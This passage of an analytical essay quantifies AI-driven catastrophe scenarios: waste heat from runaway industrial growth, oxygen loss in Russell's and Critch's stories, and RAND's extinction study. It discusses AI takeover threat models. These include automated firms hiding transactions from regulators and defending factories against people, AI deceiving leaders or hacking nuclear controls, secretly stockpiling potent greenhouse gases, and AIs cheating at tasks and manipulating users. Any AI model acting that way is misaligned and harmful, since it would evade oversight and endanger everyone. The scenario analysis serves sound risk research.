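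People could survive for some time in cooled buildings or near the poles if they could still grow food. A thousandfold increase would therefore put billions of lives at risk but not necessarily cause extinction. The sea would be no warmer, on average, than tropical seas are now.

Balbi and Lingam's next threshold is the moist greenhouse, which begins at an average temperature of about 330 K (57 °C), give or take 10 °C. Large amounts of water vapour then reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits the molecules and the hydrogen escapes to space. The planet loses its water this way over millions of years or longer. Mammals outdoors would die of heat long before then.

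### The runaway greenhouse

The formula assumes that a hotter surface always radiates more heat to space, which is not always true on a planet with oceans. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs infrared radiation. Once the air is wet enough, hardly any radiation from the ground escapes directly. The radiation that reaches space comes from a high layer of moist air whose temperature stays almost the same however hot the ground becomes. If the planet gains heat faster than that layer can radiate it, the surface keeps warming and the sea keeps evaporating, a process called a runaway greenhouse.

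Climate physicists generally put the ceiling at 280 to 300 watts per square metre. The Earth already absorbs 238, which leaves room for another 42 to 62, or about 1,000 to 1,500 times today's energy use. The figure is uncertain because clouds reflect sunlight and dry regions such as the subtropics let more heat out. But even 1,500 times today's use is far below the 10,800 times that the simple formula requires for a balance temperature of 100 °C.

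The oceans would boil away slowly after this limit was crossed. If the planet gained 20 watts per square metre more than it could radiate, evaporating all the seawater would take about 12,000 years. Industry could also reverse course, because waste heat stops as soon as the machines do, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after it is emitted. The planet might still not recover fully, because an atmosphere full of steam absorbs more sunlight than the present one and might keep the planet hot even without the waste heat. That risk would be small in the early decades, when most of the water was still in the sea.

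### The energy needed to boil an ocean

At a balance temperature of 100 °C, the surface would eventually reach 100 °C, but the oceans would take a long time to warm that much. They contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average temperature of about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of this water to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling away all the oceans would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules.

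The world now uses about 6.5 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year. Boiling the oceans away in a year would take roughly six million times today's rate of energy use. At 10,000 times today's rate, heating the water to 100 °C would take more than 80 years and evaporating it would take about 600, even if no heat escaped to space.

The top hundred metres of the sea respond to extra heat within a few years, while the deep water takes centuries to warm because it mixes slowly with the layers above. People would therefore feel most of the warming almost as soon as industry produced the heat.

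The sea would start boiling at about 100 °C, but its boiling point would rise as the weight of the steam increased the pressure at the surface. If all the oceans turned to steam, the pressure at the ground would be about 270 times what it is now, and the last of the water would have to be hotter than 350 °C to boil. The total energy required would be about the same as if all the water boiled at 100 °C, because water that boils at a higher temperature needs less additional heat to turn into steam.

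### Which fuels could supply the heat

Solar panels on the ground could not boil the oceans, because most of the light they collect would have heated the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the planet would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and efficient panels would heat the planet by 0.3 watts for each watt of power they produce. Real panels convert much less of the light into electricity, so their heating per watt of power could be several times higher. But even a completely black Earth would absorb only the 340 watts per square metre of sunlight that falls on it, and by the formula its average temperature would be about 42 °C.

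A perfectly black Earth would absorb more heat than the runaway limit allows, so the formula would no longer be reliable in that case. But solar panels on the ground could not make the Earth that dark, because most of the sunlight the Earth reflects bounces off clouds and air before reaching the ground. Wind and water power are even less of a concern, because they use energy that would have become heat anyway.

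Sunlight gathered in orbit and sent down to Earth would otherwise have missed the planet, so all of it adds heat, just as a reactor does.

Burning all the coal, oil and gas in the ground would release less than a thousandth of the energy needed to boil the oceans. Known uranium deposits that miners could recover at a reasonable cost hold about eight million tonnes. Splitting every atom of that uranium, which today's reactors come nowhere near doing, would supply about one part in 6,000 of the energy. Splitting all the uranium dissolved in seawater would supply about a tenth. Ordinary rock contains much more uranium and thorium, but extracting them would require crushing enormous amounts of granite.

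Fusion has no such fuel limit, because seawater contains far more fuel than it would take to boil the oceans. About one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that can serve as fusion fuel, and a litre contains about 34 milligrams of it. Fusing all of that, along with the products that can themselves fuse, would release about ten billion joules, roughly 4,000 times the energy needed to heat and evaporate the litre.

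No fusion reactor supplies electricity yet, and burning deuterium alone is harder than burning the deuterium-tritium mixture that most projects plan to use. The scenario therefore depends on a technology that is physically possible but that no one has made practical.

### From centuries to decades

Physicists have usually calculated the effects of waste heat by assuming ordinary economic growth. American energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. On Do the Math, Murphy starts from 12 terawatts and uses a lower rate of 2.3%, at which energy use rises tenfold each century. After 275 years, meeting demand would require covering all the land on Earth with solar panels of 20% efficiency. After 400 years, it would require all the sunlight the planet receives, captured by perfectly efficient panels over both land and oceans. After 1,350 years, demand would equal the entire output of the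 Sun.

In a later dialogue, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (Do the Math), Murphy reports that the Earth's surface would reach boiling temperature in about 400 years at this rate. The formula above gives about the same answer. He calls the assumptions behind his growth calculation "deeply flawed" and uses it to show that energy use cannot keep growing for long on historical timescales, not to forecast what will happen.

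Balbi and Lingam reach a similar conclusion for slower growth. Starting from energy use in 1800, they find that growth of about 1% a year makes a planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. By their formula, growth of exactly 1% takes about 970 years to warm the planet by 6 °C and nearly 1,200 to reach the moist greenhouse. At 2% a year, which they give as the average for the industrial era, these times fall to about 490 and 590 years.

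Another of their results seems to be wrong. They calculate that a species confined to an Earth-like planet cannot exceed about 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their power use. A rating of 0.9 corresponds to 1,000 terawatts, about 50 times what humanity uses now. By their own formula, that would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 °C, too little to make it uninhabitable. Triggering the moist greenhouse would take about 88,000 terawatts, or a rating of about 1.1. The growth times above do not depend on the 0.9 figure.

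Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, doubt that waste heat has to end growth. They combine a simple climate model with an economic model in which a growing population produces more innovation. Depending on which plausible assumptions they use, waste heat either limits economic growth within a few hundred years or never does. Faster population growth can postpone the limit by speeding up innovation, and slower population growth can postpone it too. They also find that people have switched away from scarce resources in the past, and think that growth could continue for a thousand years or more.

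They are optimistic about the value of output, but the heat of an industrial explosion would come from physical production. AI systems could also do the research that the model assigns to a growing population, in which case fewer people would not mean less innovation. Greater energy efficiency would still help, but most machines can't become much more efficient. Murphy notes that electric motors are already about 90% efficient and that power stations, at about 30%, may be able to double their efficiency once more.

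Computing has more room for improvement. Today's chips use many thousands of times the theoretical minimum energy for each operation. If computing were the new industry's main purpose, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would let it do a thousand times as much work for the same heat. But that would postpone the heat limit by only ten doublings, and only if the owners did not use the savings to run more computers.

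The table combines the heat arithmetic with the doubling times that writers on the industrial explosion discuss. It gives the years of steady growth from today's energy use, assuming that nearly all new energy comes from fusion or orbit and that industry stays on Earth. The last column includes the heat released during that growth and ignores heat lost to space.

| Doubling time | 1,000 times today's use | Moist greenhouse, by the formula | Balance temperature of 100 °C | All seawater evaporated |
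|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| One year | 10 | 12 | 13 | 22 |
| Two years | 20 | 24 | 27 | 42 |
| 30 years | 299 | 362 | 402 | 510 |

If industry doubled every year, it would take only three or four years to go from having almost no effect on the climate to making large parts of the planet uninhabitable. After six years of growth, its heat would have warmed the Earth by less than 1 °C. After ten, the Earth's equilibrium temperature would be 11 °C higher, and the sea surface would warm to match within a few years. Governments are used to environmental problems that develop slowly, and would have little time to agree on a response, although they could predict the danger from the growth rate alone.

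The generator in the Spectator review's scenario copies itself every hour, far faster than the limit of days or weeks that Davidson and Hadshar set for a whole industry. At that rate, a single one-watt machine and its copies would release enough heat to evaporate the oceans in just over three days. This calculation assumes that such a machine could be built and would never run short of materials.

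The heat would probably not stop the growth. Power stations that run on heat become less efficient as their surroundings warm. For a turbine supplied at 850 K, the theoretical maximum efficiency falls from about 65% with cooling water at 27 °C to about 56% with water at 100 °C. Many machines would need new materials and better cooling, but a fully automated industry would not need a climate that humans can survive.

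### Shielding the planet and exporting the heat

An industry could expand further on Earth if it reduced the sunlight the planet absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space and moving the planet to a wider orbit. Blocking 1% of the absorbed sunlight would offset the heat from about 60 times today's energy use. Blocking all of it would offset the heat from about 6,000 times today's use and keep today's temperature, but plants that rely on the Sun would die. Shading could therefore avert a modest amount of heating, but it could not make a six-million-fold increase in energy use safe.

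In Murphy's dialogue, the economist asks whether technology could beam waste heat into space. Murphy replies that a laser needs high-quality energy such as electricity, whereas waste heat is the low-quality energy left over after machines have done their work. Converting it back into high-quality energy, he says, is very inefficient.

A heat pump could partly get around this by moving heat from machines at 300 K to radiators at 600 K, which emit 16 times as much per square metre as they would at 300 K. Even an ideal pump would need a joule of work for each joule it moved, and the radiators would have to emit that work as heat too, so each square metre would remove only eight times as much heat from the machines. The radiators would also have to sit above most of the atmosphere, or the air would absorb much of the radiation. Enough of them would let industry exceed the limits calculated here,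 but that would require construction on a huge scale at the edge of space.

### Would it be easier to build in space?

An industry capable of boiling the oceans could probably also build factories beyond the Earth, where it would have much more room to get rid of heat. Balbi and Lingam see expansion into space as one way a species could keep growing without ruining its home planet. If the move took little time, a builder would have little reason to boil the oceans unless it was impatient or in a conflict.

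How long this would delay the builders depends on how much equipment they could launch and how fast it could multiply. If they limited the warming from waste heat to 1 °C, the formula would allow energy use on Earth to grow to about 80 times today's level, or 1,600 terawatts. Using 1% of that power for launches, at 10% efficiency, they could send about 800 million tonnes a year out of the Earth's gravity. That is about half a percent of the steel that an industry 80 times the size of today's would make in a year.

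If that half percent seeded an industry in space that doubled as fast as industry on Earth, it would be nearly eight doublings behind an industry that had kept growing on the ground. With a doubling time of ten days, the delay would be less than three months, which supports the claim that boiling the oceans would save little time. With a doubling time of one year, the delay would be almost eight years. Preparing factories in space before the Earth reached its heat limit would shorten the delay.

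The delay grows if factories multiply more slowly in space. The Moon has plenty of oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron but little carbon, nitrogen or water, so processes that work on Earth would have to be redesigned with different chemistry. Every plant would also need large radiators, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at 27 °C that gave off a gigawatt from one side would cover more than two square kilometres, though a hotter one could be smaller. But solar panels in many orbits would have almost constant sunlight. If industry doubled every two years in space but every year on Earth, the patient builder would reach six million times today's energy use about 31 years after the impatient one.

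Few people have used engineering estimates to try to settle such questions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how difficult it would be to build a Dyson swarm (better known as a Dyson sphere). Without such estimates, the claim that moving to space would cause little delay is plausible for machines that multiply within days, but much less certain for an industry of ordinary factories and rockets.

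A short delay could still matter in a race. A builder eight doublings behind is about 250 times smaller than its rival, whether the doublings take days or years. Rivalry could therefore keep countries building on Earth, just as it discourages them from limiting their industry. An agreement to limit heat would be fairly easy to monitor, since satellites can measure the infrared radiation from large industrial sites, but the parties would also need a way to punish cheating.

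Rivalry explains the early stages of heating better than the later ones. Waste heat is strongest where the machines are, so human rulers would see their own land become uninhabitable before most of the planet did. If an industry using 1,000 times today's energy occupied 1% of the Earth's surface, it would release 4,000 watts on each square metre there, about four times the strength of midday sunlight. To boil the oceans away within a year, the rulers would then have to let industry double another twelve or thirteen times. AI systems that had taken control could continue building through those doublings, unless they had some reason to spare people.

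## Loss of oxygen and damage to ocean chemistry as side effects

Machines do not breathe, eat or drink, so an automated industry could use up things that people need without harming itself. Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch, both of the University of California, Berkeley, have each described such a side-effect catastrophe, and both mention the loss of oxygen from the air. In Russell's example, a single AI system carries out a badly specified instruction, while Critch blames competition among many automated companies.

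### Russell's acid ocean

The sea absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide people emit. Dissolved carbon dioxide forms an acid, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. In *Human Compatible* (2019) and later lectures, Russell imagines people asking an AI to reverse this acidification. In an interview published as the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he supposes that the AI finds a very efficient catalytic reaction, but the reaction consumes a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen and people die over several hours.

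The example is about what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. Someone who asks a colleague to fetch a coffee assumes the colleague won't kill the other customers to get it before closing time, but a machine with a fixed objective gives weight only to what the objective mentions. Russell considers adding a rule to protect the oxygen, but the reaction might then poison the fish, and a rule about fish would leave out the seaweed. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* summarises a version from his 2021 Reith Lectures in which the AI uses up the oxygen even though a future climate summit has already allowed for the dangers of narrow objectives.

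Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from their behavior. Such a machine would have a reason to ask permission before changing the atmosphere, because it could not be sure people would accept the change. It would also have a reason to let them switch it off.

Russell's ocean story illustrates a general prediction but adds no evidence for it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he writes that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". He does not predict this particular accident or give a reaction, date or probability for it. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he suggests a different ending, in which a superintelligence controls physics in ways people don't understand and perhaps removes the heat from the atmosphere, so that everyone freezes within 20 minutes.

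### The chemistry of the example

Losing a quarter of the oxygen would not kill most people. Air at sea level would then contain about as much oxygen as air now does at 2,400 metres, slightly above the altitude of Mexico City. Airline passengers breathe similar air for hours. Some people with heart or lung disease would die, and life in the highest cities would become very hard. La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, would have the oxygen now found at 5,800 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. To kill nearly everyone at sea level, the reaction would have to remove about two-thirds of the oxygen, leaving the amount climbers now breathe at 8,000 metres.

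It is also unclear which reaction Russell means. A catalyst speeds up a reaction, but the oxygen would still need something to react with, and nitrogen is the only suitable substance plentiful enough in the air and sea. Nitrogen, oxygen and water can combine to form nitric acid. This reaction releases energy under present conditions, so the right catalyst could make it run by itself, but chemists know of none that works at ordinary temperatures. If one existed, using up a quarter of the oxygen this way would at first make the sea about as acidic as vinegar, although people had asked for it to be made less acidic.

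Some reactions do use oxygen and make seawater less acidic. Magnesium metal, for example, reacts with oxygen and water to form a base. But using this method to neutralise all the carbon dioxide that the sea has absorbed from human activity would take only about 0.01% of the atmosphere's oxygen. An AI looking for an efficient solution would have no reason to use 2,500 times as much. Russell's example is therefore a poor guide to what might go wrong, but his point about objectives still holds, because any large intervention in the sea could have a harmful effect that nobody thought to rule out.

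### Would the designer check?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), thinks such stories contradict themselves. He says they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that can transmute elements but misunderstands its instructions. Leslie (2019), in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review of Russell's book for *Nature*, likewise finds it hard to see how a machine that suffocates humanity to fix the sea could be intelligent.

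The complaint about intelligence is partly a disagreement about what the word means. Russell uses it to mean the ability to achieve objectives, whatever they are. An AI could understand that people want to breathe and still not act on that knowledge if its objective gave breathing no weight. This distinction is clearer now than it was in 2019, because today's chatbots can explain why people need oxygen. The doubt now is whether AI systems will reliably act on what they know. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, writes that today's systems try to be helpful most of the time but sometimes cheat at programming tasks or manipulate users.

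Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer in the ocean case, because a reaction that consumed a quarter of the world's oxygen would also consume oxygen in a laboratory tank, where a cheap sensor would detect it. Russell replies in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire resources and defend itself against interference. He also compares relying on such a system to boarding an untested aeroplane that has to work perfectly for ever. If he is right, checking the chemistry would not be enough, because the machine could carry out its plan over its designers' objections. But the accident would then depend on people having already lost control of the machine.

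### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario without any single all-powerful AI. Rival technology firms start selling software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another because they can agree deals faster than companies run by people. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

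Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its own industry. But its actual objectives are hard for people to interpret, because they are encoded in a large network of numbers that training has adjusted to produce good business results.

Critch then explains why nobody intervenes. Company boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them content. The companies switch to their own digital currencies, so regulators have no record of their transactions. Courts offer little help because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people are certain that the companies threaten them, the factories are well defended and supply many of people's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen gradually run down until humans can no longer survive.

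He retells the story with different details and the same ending. In one version, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. By then, shutting down the web would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. In the production web, faster competitors replace any company that slows down, so making one company's AI safe, or closing that company, would not be enough to stop the process. But the variety of his stories supports this less than it appears to, since each assumes that competition will overcome every obstacle.

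In the fastest version, automated trading organisations cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so their number doubles roughly every nine hours. That is far faster than Davidson and Hadshar think a whole industry could double.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a later version of the story that does not include the loss of oxygen. The paper classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. In its example of an event that nobody intends, humanoid robots become common from 2027, people befriend them, and some governments grant them legal rights. From 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outnumber humans as consumers and voters.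 Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable than crops, and pollution that harms only living things increases. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as a possibility to avoid, in response to people who ask how AI could kill everyone. Their dates look much too early. Even Binder's quicker path reaches 20 million robots only around its fourth year. Getting from there to eight billion would take another eight or nine doublings, or until about year 13 if robots doubled annually. The scenario could still happen later. In January 2026, Stiennon cited Critch's original post among analyses that show how humans could die out, and warned of uncontrolled AIs "producing pollution and war on an unprecedented scale".

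### The oxygen budget

Critch gives no mechanism for the loss of oxygen and no estimate of its size. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning fossil fuels now releases about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year and uses roughly 1.4 molecules of oxygen for each atom of carbon, because the fuels also contain hydrogen. This consumes about 38 billion tonnes of oxygen a year. At this rate, removing a quarter of the oxygen would take nearly 8,000 years.

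Fossil fuels would run out long before the oxygen did. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would remove 0.3% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. For a person at sea level, that would reduce the available oxygen by as much as climbing 25 metres. Geologists estimate that the ground holds around ten times as much fossil fuel in total, including deposits that nobody can extract profitably, and burning all of that would remove about 3%.

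If every plant died, people would starve long before they ran short of oxygen. Plants produce a lot of oxygen, but animals and microbes use nearly all of it when they consume plant matter. If photosynthesis stopped and all the organic matter in the world's vegetation and soils rotted, the amount of oxygen in the air would fall by less than 1%.

Metals could take up more oxygen than fossil fuels could. Turning about 2.3 kilograms of iron into rust uses up a kilogram of oxygen, so it would take about 2.8 million billion tonnes of iron to remove all the oxygen left after the fossil fuels had burned. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. The table shows simple calculations of how long each loss of oxygen would take at that rate of production if all new steel rusted immediately.

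| Process | Oxygen removed | Years at present rate | Years if output doubles every two years | Years if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning known fossil reserves | 0.3% | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Burning all estimated fossil fuel | 3% | 1,000 | 17 | 9 |
| Rusting enough steel to remove a quarter | 25% | 370,000 | 34 | 18 |
| Rusting enough steel to remove nearly all | Nearly 100% | 1.5 million | 38 | 20 |

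Even the short times for steel are too pessimistic, because most iron ore is already iron oxide. A smelter that runs on electricity releases the ore's oxygen into the air, and rusting only removes it again. A smelter that runs on coal turns that oxygen into carbon dioxide, so once the iron has rusted, the net effect is the same as burning the coal, and there is far too little coal to use up much of the atmosphere's oxygen. Aluminium and silicon also come from oxides. To lower oxygen permanently, industry would need material that has not yet fully reacted with it, such as some of the iron in ordinary rock. If that iron, counted as iron oxide, makes up about 5% of the rock, removing a quarter of the oxygen would mean crushing all the land on Earth to a depth of about 130 metres and exposing every grain to air.

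If industry and its energy use doubled every year, waste heat would become deadly after about ten years, well before the loss of oxygen did. Industry would be about 260,000 times its present size by the time its steel could remove a quarter of the oxygen. A faster chemical process would also produce heat. Burning enough fuel to use up a quarter of the oxygen within a decade would release an average of 26 watts per square metre, enough to warm the surface by nearly 8 °C even without the greenhouse effect of the carbon dioxide.

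The sea is more vulnerable than the air. Burning fossil fuels has so far removed only about 0.1% of the atmosphere's oxygen, but it has raised the air's carbon dioxide by half and the acidity of surface seawater by about 30%. The sea also holds less than a hundredth as much oxygen as the atmosphere. Seawater holds less oxygen as it warms, and fertiliser washing off farms feeds algae, whose decay can use up the oxygen near the seabed. A large and careless industry could therefore kill much of the life in the sea while the air stayed breathable.

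### Farmland and drinking water

Farmland could run short long before oxygen did. Crops cover about 11% of the world's land. If Binder's thin solar panels covered an equal area, they would supply about 36 times present energy use. An industry doubling every year would reach that level in a little over five years. The panels could go in deserts first, but owners might prefer flat land near existing factories and power lines.

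Sparing farmland would slow industry only slightly. If builders left all cropland alone, they would have 11% less land for solar panels, and an industry that doubles every year would make up the difference in about two months. The pressure to build on farmland would be stronger in a country such as India, where crops cover about half the land, and stronger everywhere once panels filled the deserts.

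Drinking water would be even easier to protect. Three litres a day for everyone on Earth comes to about nine cubic kilometres a year. Making that much from seawater would take about 0.1% of the electricity the world now generates. An industry many times larger than today's could easily supply the water, as long as someone with power over it wanted people to live.

Industrial growth alone would not cause mass starvation. If people still owned the automated companies, or could tax them, a small share of the output would buy food and water for everyone. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario depends on people first losing their income and political power.

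### Whether anyone could stop it

People would notice these losses. Scientists already measure the yearly fall in atmospheric oxygen, which is only a few molecules per million molecules of air, and satellite images can show farmland disappearing. Critch accepts that people would eventually see the danger but thinks they could not act by then. So the scenario depends on how early people understand what is happening and how much control they still have.

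Environmental treaties have had mixed results. Emissions of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer fell sharply after governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, but carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades after governments agreed in 1992 to limit greenhouse gases. The ozone-destroying chemicals came from a few producers who could develop substitutes, whereas nearly every industry burned fossil fuel. A production web would resemble the fossil-fuel case, because almost everyone would depend on its goods. But farmland lies within national borders, so a government can protect its own farmland without waiting for a treaty.

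A commenter who otherwise admires Critch's post thinks he assumes markets are more efficient than they are. Large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the most productive methods, and customers may turn against firms that do adopt them. These delays would give governments time to act, but they would matter less if the efficient companies could grow a hundredfold while the others did not grow.

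Another weakness is that a fully automated company could still serve its shareholders, who need food and air like everyone else. If its AI did what they wanted, it would not pursue a profit that was going to kill them. A defender of Critch can reply that this fails for shared resources. Each company gains all the profit from its own pollution but suffers only a small part of the damage, so companies that serve their owners faithfully can still ruin the air for all of them. Governments already use taxes and bans to deal with this problem. Critch thinks the dangers are manageable, and suggests giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to compete.

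His stories end in disaster only because such measures come too late or fail, and then competition alone no longer explains the outcome. A government ready to use force can close a factory however profitable it is, but the factories in the production web are too well defended. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, people try to regain control by force and the machines kill them "as pests". The starvation that follows may be unplanned, but an AI takeover would already have happened.

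## Deliberate heating of the climate and the RAND study

In Russell's and Critch's stories, nobody sets out to kill everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research institute RAND, instead examines whether an AI that was trying to make humanity extinct could succeed. The three researchers expected the answer to be no, but they found one scenario that they called a true extinction threat, in which someone fills the air with greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide.

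### How the study worked

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The three researchers then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

The RAND team did not count a war that killed billions as extinction if a few thousand people survived, because Vermeer thinks a population of that size could eventually restore the species. With more than eight billion people alive, an attacker could leave alive no more than about one in a million. The team applied this test to nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately changing the climate to kill people. They left open whether an AI would ever try.

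They also doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction are much use to policymakers. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Vermeer's more recent view that such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rely on untestable assumptions. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. RAND's approach partly meets that standard, because anyone can check whether a given number of warheads or tonnes of gas would kill everybody, though not whether some future AI could get hold of them.

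### Nuclear war and pathogens

Vermeer's team judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all farmland with fallout. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Climate modellers have estimated that famine after a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion alive.

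Hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived the asteroid impact, so the comparison is less comforting than it seems. But humans can store food, catch fish and heat their homes, which gives them a better chance of surviving than large dinosaurs had.

The finding also depends on the size of today's arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told The Debrief that causing extinction would take "more and bigger bombs", but that a country could apparently build such an arsenal if it really wanted to. An industry a hundred times larger than today's could build one more easily.

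An AI would first have to get the weapons launched. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the routes that the RAND researchers considered: a government might give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or falsified technical data, or it might break into the control systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers concluded that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that this could change if AI became part of the decision-making chain or gained unauthorized access.

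Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that shut themselves off. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to shipping, and nobody there died of the influenza that killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa.

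An attacker would have to hunt down such communities by other means while the workers who run power stations and data centres were dying. The authors expect the infrastructure that AI now depends on to fail at that point. They could not determine whether the scenario is a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

Other experts disagree about how hard the earlier steps would be. In the Scripps News report, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares thinks an AI might do the work itself in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions. He says that if it were easy to get every condition right, designing drugs would be easy too.

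In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Vermeer's colleague Jeff Alstott worries about someone bringing back smallpox, because lack of knowledge has historically been a barrier to biological weapons and AI could supply that knowledge. This is compatible with Xing's point, since reviving a known disease is very different from inventing one that kills everybody. A smallpox outbreak could be an enormous catastrophe, but people have survived the disease before.

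### Why carbon dioxide would not be enough

The Earth's surface loses heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide in the air already absorbs most of this radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so adding more mainly affects wavelengths it absorbs weakly. Each doubling of carbon dioxide therefore traps about the same amount of extra heat, although it takes twice as much gas as the doubling before.

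The gases that concern RAND absorb radiation at wavelengths that otherwise pass through the air fairly easily. They are so scarce in the atmosphere that the amount already there barely weakens the effect of each extra tonne. One of the strongest in industrial use traps about 24,000 times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

These gases also build up more readily than carbon dioxide. Plants and the sea absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but almost none of these gases. Very little in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for hundreds or thousands of years.

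Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, to the poles if necessary. But he writes that a few hundred million tonnes of the stronger gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, therefore calls this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

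That amount looks too small. By standard figures for one of the strongest gases, 300 million tonnes would trap about 7 watts per square metre. The usual estimate is about 3 °C of warming for every 4 watts, so the planet would warm by about 5 °C, or by 8 or 9 °C with 500 million tonnes. Billions of people might die as harvests failed and the tropics became dangerously hot. But the coasts of the Arctic and Antarctica would still be cool enough to live on, which is why Vermeer does not expect ordinary warming to cause extinction. Leaving nowhere habitable would take several times as much gas, or a climate much more sensitive than scientists usually estimate.

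To trap the same 7 watts per square metre, the air would have to hold about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. That means adding roughly 8,000 billion tonnes, about 27,000 times the mass of the stronger gas. At present rates of emission, adding that much would take around 400 years.

### How long it would take and who would notice

The world makes on the order of a million tonnes of refrigerants and related fluorinated gases a year, most of them much weaker greenhouse gases than the strongest ones. At that rate, making 300 million tonnes would take about three centuries. Making it in ten years would require about 30 times the present output. If production doubled every year, as Binder thinks an automated economy could manage, the total would reach 300 million tonnes in about eight years.

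Most of the surface warming would follow within years or decades. Unless industry had already grown enormously, the plan would therefore take roughly 10 to 30 years from the first new factory to the worst of the heat, which would be slow for an AI trying to act quickly.

The RAND study describes a scenario in which an AI secretly makes and stores the gas before releasing it. But the factories would need a great deal of electricity and construction, and mines would have to supply several times as much of the main raw material as they do now. Factory owners would want to know who was buying the gas, and inspectors would ask where it was going.

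Monitoring stations could detect any leaked gas, since they can measure gases of this kind at a few parts per trillion. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Making 30 million tonnes a year would involve more than 2,000 times as much gas as that increase. But the precedent is only partly reassuring, because emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists reported them.

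People could also respond after a release by putting reflective particles high in the air. Reflecting about 3% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs would offset 7 watts per square metre, and the particles might do this within a year or two. People would have to keep replacing them for as long as the gas lasted, which could be longer than any government has existed. Unlike waste heat, the warming from these gases would continue even if everyone who made them had died.

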